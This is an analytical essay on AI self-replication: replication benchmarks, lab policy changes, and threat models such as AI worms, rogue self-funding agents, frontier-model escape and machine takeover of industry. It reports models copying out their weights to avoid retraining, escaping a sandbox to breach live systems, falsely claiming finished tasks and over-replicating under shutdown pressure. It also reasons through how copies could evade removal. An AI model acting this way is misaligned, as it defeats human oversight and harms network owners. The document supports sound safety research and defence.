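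A replicator is more dangerous if it can adapt to what defenders do. Suppose each copy makes an average of 3.3 more over an average lifetime of ten days, so that a single copy grows to a population of about 1,100 in 30 days. Defenders then find a method that cuts the average lifetime to two days. If the replicator can't change, its numbers fall below ten within another month. If it finds a way round the method after a week, when about 340 copies remain, the population is back to 1,100 five days later. The defenders have gained 12 days and need a new method.

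More intelligence can also lower R, because fewer computers are powerful enough to run a more capable model, and the model's extra skill may not make up for that.

The effect on harm is harder to quantify. People notice when their computers fail or their crops die, and they often remove the cause, so a simple replicator that does a lot of damage may not last long. Freitas's machines avoid this by waiting to do damage until there are enough of them, but their designer has to choose the moment in advance. A replicator with operating intelligence could itself choose both the moment and the target, after seeing how people were responding.

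## What should a test of autonomous replication measure?

Researchers began testing AI models for replication in 2023, when no model was close to copying itself. The non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, was interested in a wider ability than self-copying, which it named *autonomous replication and adaptation*. An AI system with this ability could make money, use it to get computing power, install its weights and scaffold on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The definition didn't require the system to steal its own weights, because METR wanted to include cases where somebody had already leaked them.

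### Twelve tasks in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files, and the hardest included a simulated phishing attack. Each agent tried each task once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded.

Pan and colleagues single out three of the tasks as parts of self-replication: setting up an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making an agent restart automatically. No agent completed any of them. In the restart task, the Claude agent issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

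METR had chosen tasks it thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so agents that failed most of them were probably far from able to replicate. But the researchers warned that someone could build a stronger agent from the same model with a better scaffold or more training. They may have already seen this with GPT-4, whose released version completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless, not better at replicating.

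### RepliBench and the logic of necessary steps

AISI's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, applies METR's reasoning more systematically. To design it, Black, Stickland and colleagues adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to everything that must happen first. They divided replication into four areas and wrote 86 tasks in 20 families.

| Area | Example task | How the best models did in early 2025 |
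|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a simulated cloud company | Good at renting servers and making cryptocurrency payments, but failed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's files from a protected server | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto new machines | Set up a copy that can set up another copy | Struggled |
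| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep agents running reliably |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model can reach 50% while succeeding in fewer than 7% of single attempts (1 − 0.933<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.5). This measure is sensible if an agent can fail nine times without consequences, but not if somebody will shut it down after its first mistake.

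A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, AISI argues, although passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

Failing a task is strong evidence that a model can't replicate only if every way of replicating requires that task. An agent that can't pass an identity check will struggle to open a bank account, but it could still use cryptocurrency, find a human sponsor, or break into a computer instead of renting one, as the agents in Air and colleagues' tests did. An open-weight model can skip the tasks that involve obtaining weights.

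Scores rose quickly in AISI's later results, which covered 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. Other researchers demonstrated full replication cycles in 2026, but on easy targets.

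*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan team's test results as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the RepliBench results as weak evidence that they can't. The results conflict less than these ratings suggest, because the Fudan models didn't face RepliBench's identity checks, guarded weights or tests of long-term survival.

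### Why one success rate misleads

Suppose copying takes five steps, and an agent completes each one 80% of the time. If failures at different steps are independent, it completes the whole chain 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of the time. With five independent tries, its chance of completing the chain at least once is about 86%. A tester could correctly report the agent's success rate as 80%, 33% or 86%.

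Unless testers assume that steps fail independently, they can infer much less about the whole chain from the scores for single steps. Suppose an agent scores 80% on each of five steps. If it fails every step in the same 20% of runs, perhaps because it misunderstood the job, it completes the other 80%. But it completes none if each step fails in a different 20% of runs. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so testers have to run the complete chain to measure it.

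It also matters whether the agent has to start again after a failure. If it can keep its progress and try each step twice, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 82%. That is nearly as good as five tries from the beginning.

Retrying helps less when the same obstacle causes every failure. The table shows how likely each of three agents is to copy itself onto a randomly chosen machine if it keeps trying. All three succeed in 33% of first attempts.

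| Why the agent succeeds 33% of the time | One try | Five tries | Twenty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has the same chance on every machine | 33% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Half the machines are impossible, and it succeeds in about two-thirds of tries on the rest | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-thirds of the machines are impossible, and it always succeeds on the rest | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An agent that can move on to other machines is less limited. If each of these agents tried 20 machines once, it would make between six and seven copies on average. So the average success rate over a realistic mix of machines is more useful for estimating R than the chance of eventually getting into a particular machine. But if the problem is in the agent itself, for example because it can't install its own software, it will fail on every machine.

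Failed attempts can also get the agent shut down. Suppose each failure carries a 20% risk that somebody notices the agent and stops it. The agent with a 33% chance of success per attempt then has a 71% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts (0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2)).

A test with few attempts can easily miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. To rule out a success rate of 3% with the same confidence, testers need about 100 failures in a row. Low rates matter because a replicator may get thousands of attempts.

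### Whether a model can, and whether it would

An AI model might be able to replicate but never try to. Ability matters most for deliberate misuse, because a person can tell the model to replicate. A model that spread without anyone's instruction would need both the ability and the tendency to do so.

Testers must avoid mistaking a model's reluctance for inability. When METR's agents refused a task, the researchers changed the refusal, such as "I cannot complete this task", to a sentence in which the agent said it would make a plan, and then let it continue. In one run they had to do this ten times.

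A model can score low because it avoids or refuses a task, and avoidance can be harder to spot than refusal. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others skipped parts that seemed unethical. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to go on.

A model could also fail on purpose to hide what it can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for reasoning about failing on purpose and found none. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. AISI says its search could have missed a model that failed on purpose without writing down its reasons.

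### Copying without being told to

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure models' tendency to replicate. They tested 21 models in two settings, ten times each, without telling them to do so. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and could use the ordinary commands for starting and stopping copies of the service.

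In the overload setting, the service was receiving too many requests and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level, for which two extra copies were enough. In the shutdown setting, an outside process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers counted this task as complete if the agent set up a separate service that the process wasn't removing.

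The main measure was how often an agent made more copies than the job required. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Too many copies, overload | Too many copies, shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% of trials | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0% | 70% |
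| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every overload trial, so a success rate alone wouldn't distinguish them. But over ten trials Qwen2.5-72B made 66 copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 made only the 20 needed. The order of these two models reversed in the shutdown setting, so a single test of tendency doesn't predict well what a model will do in different circumstances.

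Zhang and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under pressure. The agents had permission to manage the cluster and jobs that called for extra copies, and an engineer given the same instructions might well have started some too. The copies also stayed on machines that the cluster's owner controlled. The results are reasonable evidence that some agents waste resources they already have, but weak evidence that they would try to escape anyone's control.

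Zhang and colleagues also ran the overload setting with an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. With that instruction, o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it replicated in three. They take this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a rule, but the difference is only one trial.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether under both instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial, according to the researchers' figures, although they write that the Claude models complied perfectly.

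The claim that step-by-step reasoning makes agents more restrained is also doubtful. In the overload setting, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and 100% without it. In the shutdown setting, the published risk score was again lower with reasoning, at 0.70 compared with 0.85 without it. But the model made too many copies in 70% of those trials with reasoning and 40% without it. Under the researchers' formula, a model with a 40% rate can't score above 0.70, so they may have swapped the two scores.

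### How companies stopped tracking replication

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to give replication more weight in their safety rules than they do now. Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" a trigger for stricter safeguards in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary commitments. A model would reach the trigger if it succeeded in 50% of a set of autonomy tasks, or if it could do so after extra training or other improvements costing less than 1% of the original training.

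In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and mentions replication only as an example of a related concern. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster, but wouldn't automatically apply stricter ones. Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while it was learning about the threats, and that it now believed replication at the level it had first considered didn't require the stricter safeguards.

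A LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes an Anthropic evaluation report that used five such tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This rule makes it harder to miss an ability that a model has but uses unreliably. If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one would pass a task about 65% of the time.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for replication. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic dropped replication when it completely rewrote the policy that February, and the policy's list of changes includes no separate reason for doing so.

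OpenAI used to track replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds, because OpenAI considered the threat models for replication not mature enough. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. Under the framework, OpenAI could later respond by making replication a tracked category. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

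The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly objected to the move. He argued that autonomy was developing rapidly and that RepliBench, published the same week, showed models getting close to autonomous replication.

The companies' approach is defensible because copying does little harm in itself, and both companies still track some of the abilities that could make the copies harmful. OpenAI also excludes from its definition of replication cases that rely on abilities it tracks elsewhere, so a model that spread by breaking into computers could fall under its cybersecurity category.

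But thresholds for other abilities can miss harm that comes from the number of copies. A model that writes mediocre scams might stay below every threshold, yet a million copies of it could do serious damage. A growing population of copies may also be very hard to remove, which is relevant to OpenAI's condition about irreversible harm.

Restoring the thresholds would solve only part of the problem, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies apply only to their own models. All the models that have copied their own weights in tests were open-weight models released by other companies.

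### What a better test would report

If replication depends largely on logistics, testers should report what the agent had to work with as well as how often it succeeded. The difficulty of the targets matters most, because it affects the time and money needed for each copy. Suppose an agent makes one attempt an hour, each attempt costs $10, and each copy lasts 50 hours on average before somebody removes it.

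| Attempts that succeed | Time per copy | Cost per copy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 hours | $30 | 16.5 |
| 5% | 20 hours | $200 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 50 hours | $500 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 hours | $1,000 | 0.5 |

The same agent could be in the top row on deliberately vulnerable machines and in the bottom row on a well-run company network. A test on easy machines alone can't show whether the agent's population would grow in the real world. Testers should include well-defended machines in realistic proportions and count the time and money that the agent wastes on them.

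The table also shows why a test should include the removal of copies. If defenders cut a copy's average lifetime from 50 hours to 10, R falls to 3.3 in the top row and 0.5 in the next, so only the agent in the top row could keep spreading. Testers could let a team of defenders remove copies from an isolated network for several weeks. Some trials should use fixed defences, and others should let the defenders learn from what they see.

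A simple worm with no AI model, run in the same network as the agent, would be a useful comparison. If the worm survived as long as the agent, the agent's operating intelligence would have added little to its survival. If the agent recovered after the defenders changed their methods and the worm did not, the test would have measured the value of adapting.

Reports should also list everything that people supplied to the agent. METR gave its agents login details for most tasks that needed an account, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing task. That was sensible for testing individual skills, but a replicator would have to get these things itself. Testers could remove one item at a time, such as the money, the ready-made software or the address of the next machine, and report how far the success rate fell. This would show which missing resource most limits the agent, and so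 where defenders could best intervene.

Small open-weight models need careful testing too, since many more computers can run them. The tests also need good scaffolds, or they will underestimate what the models can do. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a software-engineering test by almost 40%, although the gap had since narrowed. Even Anthropic, a well-funded company, acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best.

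### Why the most capable models should still come first

New abilities usually appear first in the most capable models. In late 2025, AISI put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, defenders will have a few months to prepare between when a closed model passes a realistic replication test and when anyone can download an equally capable one.

The company that owns a closed model can also act on the result by delaying the release, restricting who uses the model or watching its accounts more closely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Kinniment and colleagues wanted developers to test models during training as well, because a much larger model might gain the ability before anyone checked.

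A failure by the most capable model is also more informative than a failure by a small one. If the most capable model can't replicate against realistic defences, even with a good scaffold and hundreds of attempts, most weaker models probably can't either. But a smaller Qwen model did better than a larger one in the Palisade tests, so testers should still check a few small models that are unusually good at agent tasks.

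Capable models could also supply the design intelligence that small ones lack. Someone might use a closed model to write the scaffold for an open-weight model, which then spreads without the closed model's help. Testing only whether the closed model can copy itself would miss this. A safer and more complete test would have the closed model improve a small model's scaffold inside an isolated network, and measure how much more often the small model then copied itself.

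## Which threat models depend on highly capable AI?

People who worry about self-copying AI have at least four dangers in mind. Someone might release an AI worm. A modestly capable model might spread without human help and earn enough to cover its costs. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, might escape from the company that built it. Or machines might take over all of industry and stop needing people. Each is a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen and what abilities each step requires. Some steps require general intelligence from the replicator itself, while others mainly require supplies.

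### People release an AI worm

A person who releases a worm supplies the motive, the first machine and most of the design, so the AI model has less to do than in the other threat models.

| Step | General intelligence the worm needs | Supplies it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None, because a person decides to release it | An open-weight model and one GPU |
| Enter machines | Little if they share one flaw, more if each is different | Many machines with weaknesses |
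| Install copies | Little if people wrote the tools | Some machines with GPUs |
| Do damage | Little if a person chose the targets | Machines that people depend on |

Air and colleagues think both governments and criminals have reasons to use such worms, for example to evade sanctions, gather intelligence or keep their access to a network after defenders respond.

A worm can do great harm without AI. Guan and colleagues give two examples from 2017. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw that could have been patched months earlier. Each worm had a fixed set of exploits, so defenders could stop it by patching the flaws it used.

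Fixing a single flaw is a less effective defence against an AI worm. Suppose a machine has four separate weaknesses, and the worm has a 40% chance of exploiting each one. If those chances are independent, it gets in 87% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>). Fixing one weakness lowers this only to 78%, and fixing three still leaves 40%. Slammer relied on one particular flaw, so fixing that flaw blocked it.

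AI also changes the economics of hacking. Skilled attackers can adapt to each target, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable ones. Ordinary worms spread cheaply but can enter only the machines that their exploits fit. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm removes this trade-off, and that the attacker pays nothing extra for each new machine because the worm runs on stolen computers. Their main experiments give weaker support to the claim about cost, because the copies used the researchers' own pool of GPUs.

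### A modest model pays its own way

METR named this threat model *rogue replication* in 2024. Air and colleagues describe it as a distinct class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation that uses agents might believe it had shut them down while copies kept running elsewhere, taking actions that others could still trace back to it. Nobody would have the authority to order a shutdown on every network at once.

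| Step | General intelligence the model needs | Supplies it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Get loose | None if it is open-weight and a person starts it | A first computer |
| Rent more computers | Little, unless the seller checks identity | Money and available GPUs |
| Earn the rent | A good deal, and more as competition grows | Customers, or people to defraud |
| Stay running | Little if nobody looks for it, a good deal if police do | Several sellers, ideally in different countries |

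The last two steps may require a fairly capable model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a METR estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete software tasks that take weeks. It reports that GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. According to METR figures cited by Air and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about spring 2027.

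A model with 27 billion weights has already copied itself across three servers in under three hours. It could probably do this because copying onto an easy target is a short task, whereas paying the bills and avoiding shutdown takes months of mostly sound decisions.

Rogue AIs could also find it harder to earn money as AI improves. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone rogue copy could not survive in a crowded market for AI labour, because any company could run a new AI worker for less than the copy must spend to keep running. Suppose companies can run an agent for $1 an hour, and competition has pushed the price of its work down to $1.10 an hour. A rogue copy that rents a GPU for $1.50 an hour would lose 40 cents an hour. Crime might not cover its expenses either, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could run their own agents more cheaply.

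This argument applies to copies that rent their computers. A copy on a stolen computer has almost no hardware costs, so it could keep most of the $1.10. If AI labour becomes very cheap, the surviving replicators will probably be those that steal their computers, and they will need much the same capabilities as a computer worm.

Researchers also disagree about whether the authorities could stop a population of AIs that rents its computers. Those who think it would be hard note that nobody tracks most GPUs, and that some companies rent out powerful servers without checking the customer's identity. One participant in the debate had just rented three servers this way, with eight H100s each. Governments also might not try very hard. Another participant knew of no law anywhere that forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it obeys other laws. Shutting down every copy could also take the cooperation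 of dozens of countries.

Those who think rogue agents would be easier to eliminate reply that a large population would be detected. Agents that spent millions of dollars on computing would resemble a big criminal organisation, and police could follow the payments. These views are compatible if the population stays small. One researcher who expects rogue agents to be hard to eliminate does not claim that they could get even 5% of the world's GPUs.

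### Was the field neglecting this danger?

In 2024, some AI safety researchers argued that their field was paying too little attention to autonomous replication. They thought it would probably be too late to act once an open-weight model could earn more than its computers cost and adapt to avoid shutdown. People would already have shared the weights too widely to delete them. Switching off the internet to stop the model would disrupt food supplies to cities, and the model could spread again if it survived in even one place.

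They estimated a 60% chance that such a model would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control, and called for a treaty to stop such models from spreading. Grey and Segerie made a similar case in 2025. They expect copies that hide better or earn more to displace the rest, until people can no longer restore oversight.

Critics replied that rogue copies would operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading shutdown. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a fraction of the computing power. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI models sensitive jobs, including AI research. Any with harmful goals would already be close to important institutions and wouldn't need to escape. The critics added that researchers had introduced replication tests mainly as a convenient measure of general danger, and that people later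 came to treat replication itself as the threat.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Rogue copies might keep improving while the companies' models did not. The critics thought a world organised enough to impose a slowdown could also cut off most of the copies' computing power. Others expected finding every rogue copy to be harder than restraining a few companies. One of them guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

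The critics also considered natural selection much slower than deliberate design. One supporter of the original argument largely accepted this, but expected developers of open-weight models to do much of the improving. That is a plausible route to better replicators, but it means the danger would come largely from progress in open-weight models, which would continue even if no model ever copied itself.

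The experiments with AI worms revived the dispute in 2026. One sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models, because companies would use stronger models to find and fix flaws first. The sceptic allowed for exceptions, such as AI companies neglecting their own security. For every ten million GPUs in the world, even 1% would be enough to run 100,000 copies of a model that fits on one GPU.

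The forecast also depends on organisations using the defences available to them. A security practitioner who joined the debate estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. That estimate may be too high, because the practitioner's customers often call when they are already under attack. But the practitioner also said that IT departments rarely run the simple scripts that can find the most serious problems, and organisations that don't use the tools they have won't be helped by better AI tools.

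### A frontier model escapes

A closed frontier model faces two barriers that an open-weight worm does not. Air and colleagues note that it would have to take its weights out of the company or recreate them, and that it might then need specialised hardware. It could try to avoid the second barrier by training a smaller model to imitate it, but that model would probably be less capable.

It would also need some tendency to escape, since nobody would have told it to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues worry that this could change as companies train models to pursue long-term goals,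 because a model that keeps running is more likely to achieve them.

High capability would help an escaped model in three ways: it could enter harder targets, earn more and survive longer.

There is already evidence that frontier models can enter harder targets than the deliberately vulnerable machines in most replication tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems in July. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but at first didn't know which model it used. To escape fully, a model would also have to get its weights out and run them elsewhere.

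Larger earnings matter because the hardware is expensive. In one rough estimate, a 10-terabyte model is split across 20 servers with eight H100s each. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per H100, those 160 chips would cost about $438 an hour, or nearly $74,000 a week. By the same estimate, they could produce perhaps 15,000 tokens a second if the connections between the servers were fast enough. That would support 300 agents at 50 tokens a second, each of which would have to earn only about $1.46 an hour to cover the hardware. A very large model might therefore be able to pay for its own hardware, but only if it could keep hundreds of agents in paid work at once.

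A capable model might survive longer by dividing itself into groups that hide in different ways. Suppose there are 50 groups, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year. If all the groups use the same method, one discovery could expose them all. If their methods are independent, about five groups survive on average, and the chance of finding all 50 is 0.5% (0.9<sup>50</sup>). Groups running the same model would probably share some mistakes, so the real chance of finding them all should be higher. More groups would also need more hardware, and a model that fills 160 H100s couldn't easily run 50 groups.

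In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected more robust "rogue deployments" to become substantially more plausible within months. Rogue deployments are AI agents that run without their developer's permission, and they can start on the developer's own computers. A model that started there would already have its weights and hardware in place, and would mainly have to avoid being noticed.

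### Machines replace human industry

An AI model can copy its weights in minutes, but copying them doesn't create more chips or power stations. People run the power stations, repair the grid and staff the chip factories. One participant in a debate about AI takeover argued that without people the grid would collapse within days, and the generators would break down within weeks or months. If so, an AI that killed or disabled most people too early would cut off its own supply of electricity and new chips.

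Another participant replied that a few machines might survive. In this thought experiment, everyone has died, and one AI as capable as John von Neumann runs on a single chip with its own solar panel. It controls two robots, which collect chips and panels from houses and data centres and build more robots from scrap. Each chip they recover can run another copy of the AI. The AI gradually learns to make new chips, perhaps with slower machines that are much easier to build than those in modern factories. The first participant accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry this way, but expected the process to be slow and painful.

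The scenario requires an extremely capable AI and a huge stock of parts that people have already made. The chips are vitamin parts, meaning parts the system needs but can't yet make, and the AI has to learn to make them before the old ones wear out. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in about 13.5 years, and only about a fifth would be left after 30. Careful maintenance could extend that time, but copying the software could not.

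An AI might also take control without replacing human workers, by paying, persuading or threatening people to keep industry running. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and did not have to build its industry himself. But his rise took years, and he started with a powerful position in the ruling party. An AI that followed a similar path would depend on people for a long time, which would give them chances to notice and resist.

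To stop depending on people, an AI would need machines that could do all the physical work people do. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production, averaged across all types, doubles about every three years. The main component limiting production is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement; most other components are not a constraint. Current reducer supplies would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but says output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open.

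AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades as it does now. The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. These purchases matter because a robot factory can't keep doubling its output unless the industries that supply its steel, motors and electricity grow too.

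A simplified example shows how an economy could grow that fast. Suppose a set of automated industries has $100 billion of machinery and can make $70 billion of new machinery a year. If all the new machinery immediately goes to work making more, the total grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year (0.693 / 0.7). If half the output goes to other uses, doubling takes about two years.

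The two published estimates differ mainly because they describe different situations. Epoch AI's estimate of three years reflects the current trend in factories that people run. AI Frontiers assumes that AI can do human work in general, and argues that building the machinery for physical work would then be relatively straightforward. Robots have not yet shown that they can do all this work reliably.

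The difference greatly affects how long people would have to respond. Suppose humanoid production reaches 500,000 a year, and each robot does the work of four people because it needs no sleep or time off. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 875 million robots. Factories could build that many in about ten years if production then doubled every year, or about 26 years if it doubled every three. This estimate ignores robots wearing out, and purpose-built machines would do many jobs better than humanoids.

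### Which defences come first?

Some people expect low-capability replicators to come first and do serious but limited harm. Computer worms have already caused billions of dollars in damage, and small open-weight models can now complete the copying cycle on easy targets. They want to start with standard security on ordinary computers, because existing models are already capable enough to cause this kind of harm.

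Others think attention should go to the most capable models, because only those could outwit defenders, gain control of institutions or run industry without people, and so turn self-replication into a catastrophe. Hospitals and companies recovered from WannaCry and NotPetya, and a worm run by a modestly capable model would face defenders with better models and far more computing power.

Both views can be right about what happens first, but they differ on how much early harm would help society prepare. Some of those who worry most about capable models think that small outbreaks would serve as warnings and give defenders practice. Others fear that people would get used to rogue agents as a background nuisance, like spam. The history of worms gives this fear some support, since many machines still did not have an available fix installed when WannaCry struck, 14 years after Slammer.

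| Defence | Against an AI worm | Against a model that pays its own way | Against an escaped frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and isolating devices | Removes targets | Helps only if the model steals computers | Helps, but the model may find new flaws |
| Checking who rents computing power | Does little | Limits its main supply | Makes large rentals harder |
| Protecting weights | Does nothing if they are already public | Does nothing if they are already public | Blocks an essential step |
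| Limiting capability | Leaves fewer usable targets | Makes earning and hiding harder | Can prevent the threat |

Patching works best when defenders combine it with faster detection. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy making one attempt an hour would make 240 in that time. If 1% succeeded, R would be 2.4. Detecting and removing copies within one day would cut R to 0.24, even if no machine became harder to enter.

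Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and fix weaknesses, and dividing networks so that a copy on one machine can't easily reach the rest. Clark suggests that people may have to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Such agents could protect machines whose owners do nothing. But if they entered those machines without permission, they would be breaking in too, and a mistake in their design could spread widely.

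Checking who rents computing power would work better against large models than small ones. Running a model that needs 160 H100s would require one conspicuous order or many smaller ones, while a small model can run on a gaming card somebody already owns. The checks would also have to cover most sellers, or replicators would rent from the others.

Protecting weights matters most for closed models, and their size makes them easier to protect. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights to 100 megabits a second, copying out a 10-terabyte model would take more than nine days. But the limit would not stop a rogue deployment on the company's own computers, so the company would have to monitor those as well.

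Limiting capability is the only one of these defences that could also prevent machines from replacing human industry. Delaying or restricting a model would help only until another developer released something similar. It could also deprive defenders of a tool they need, because the models best at breaking into computers are often the best at finding flaws to fix. Giving defenders access before the public would reduce this problem, provided they used the time to secure their computers.
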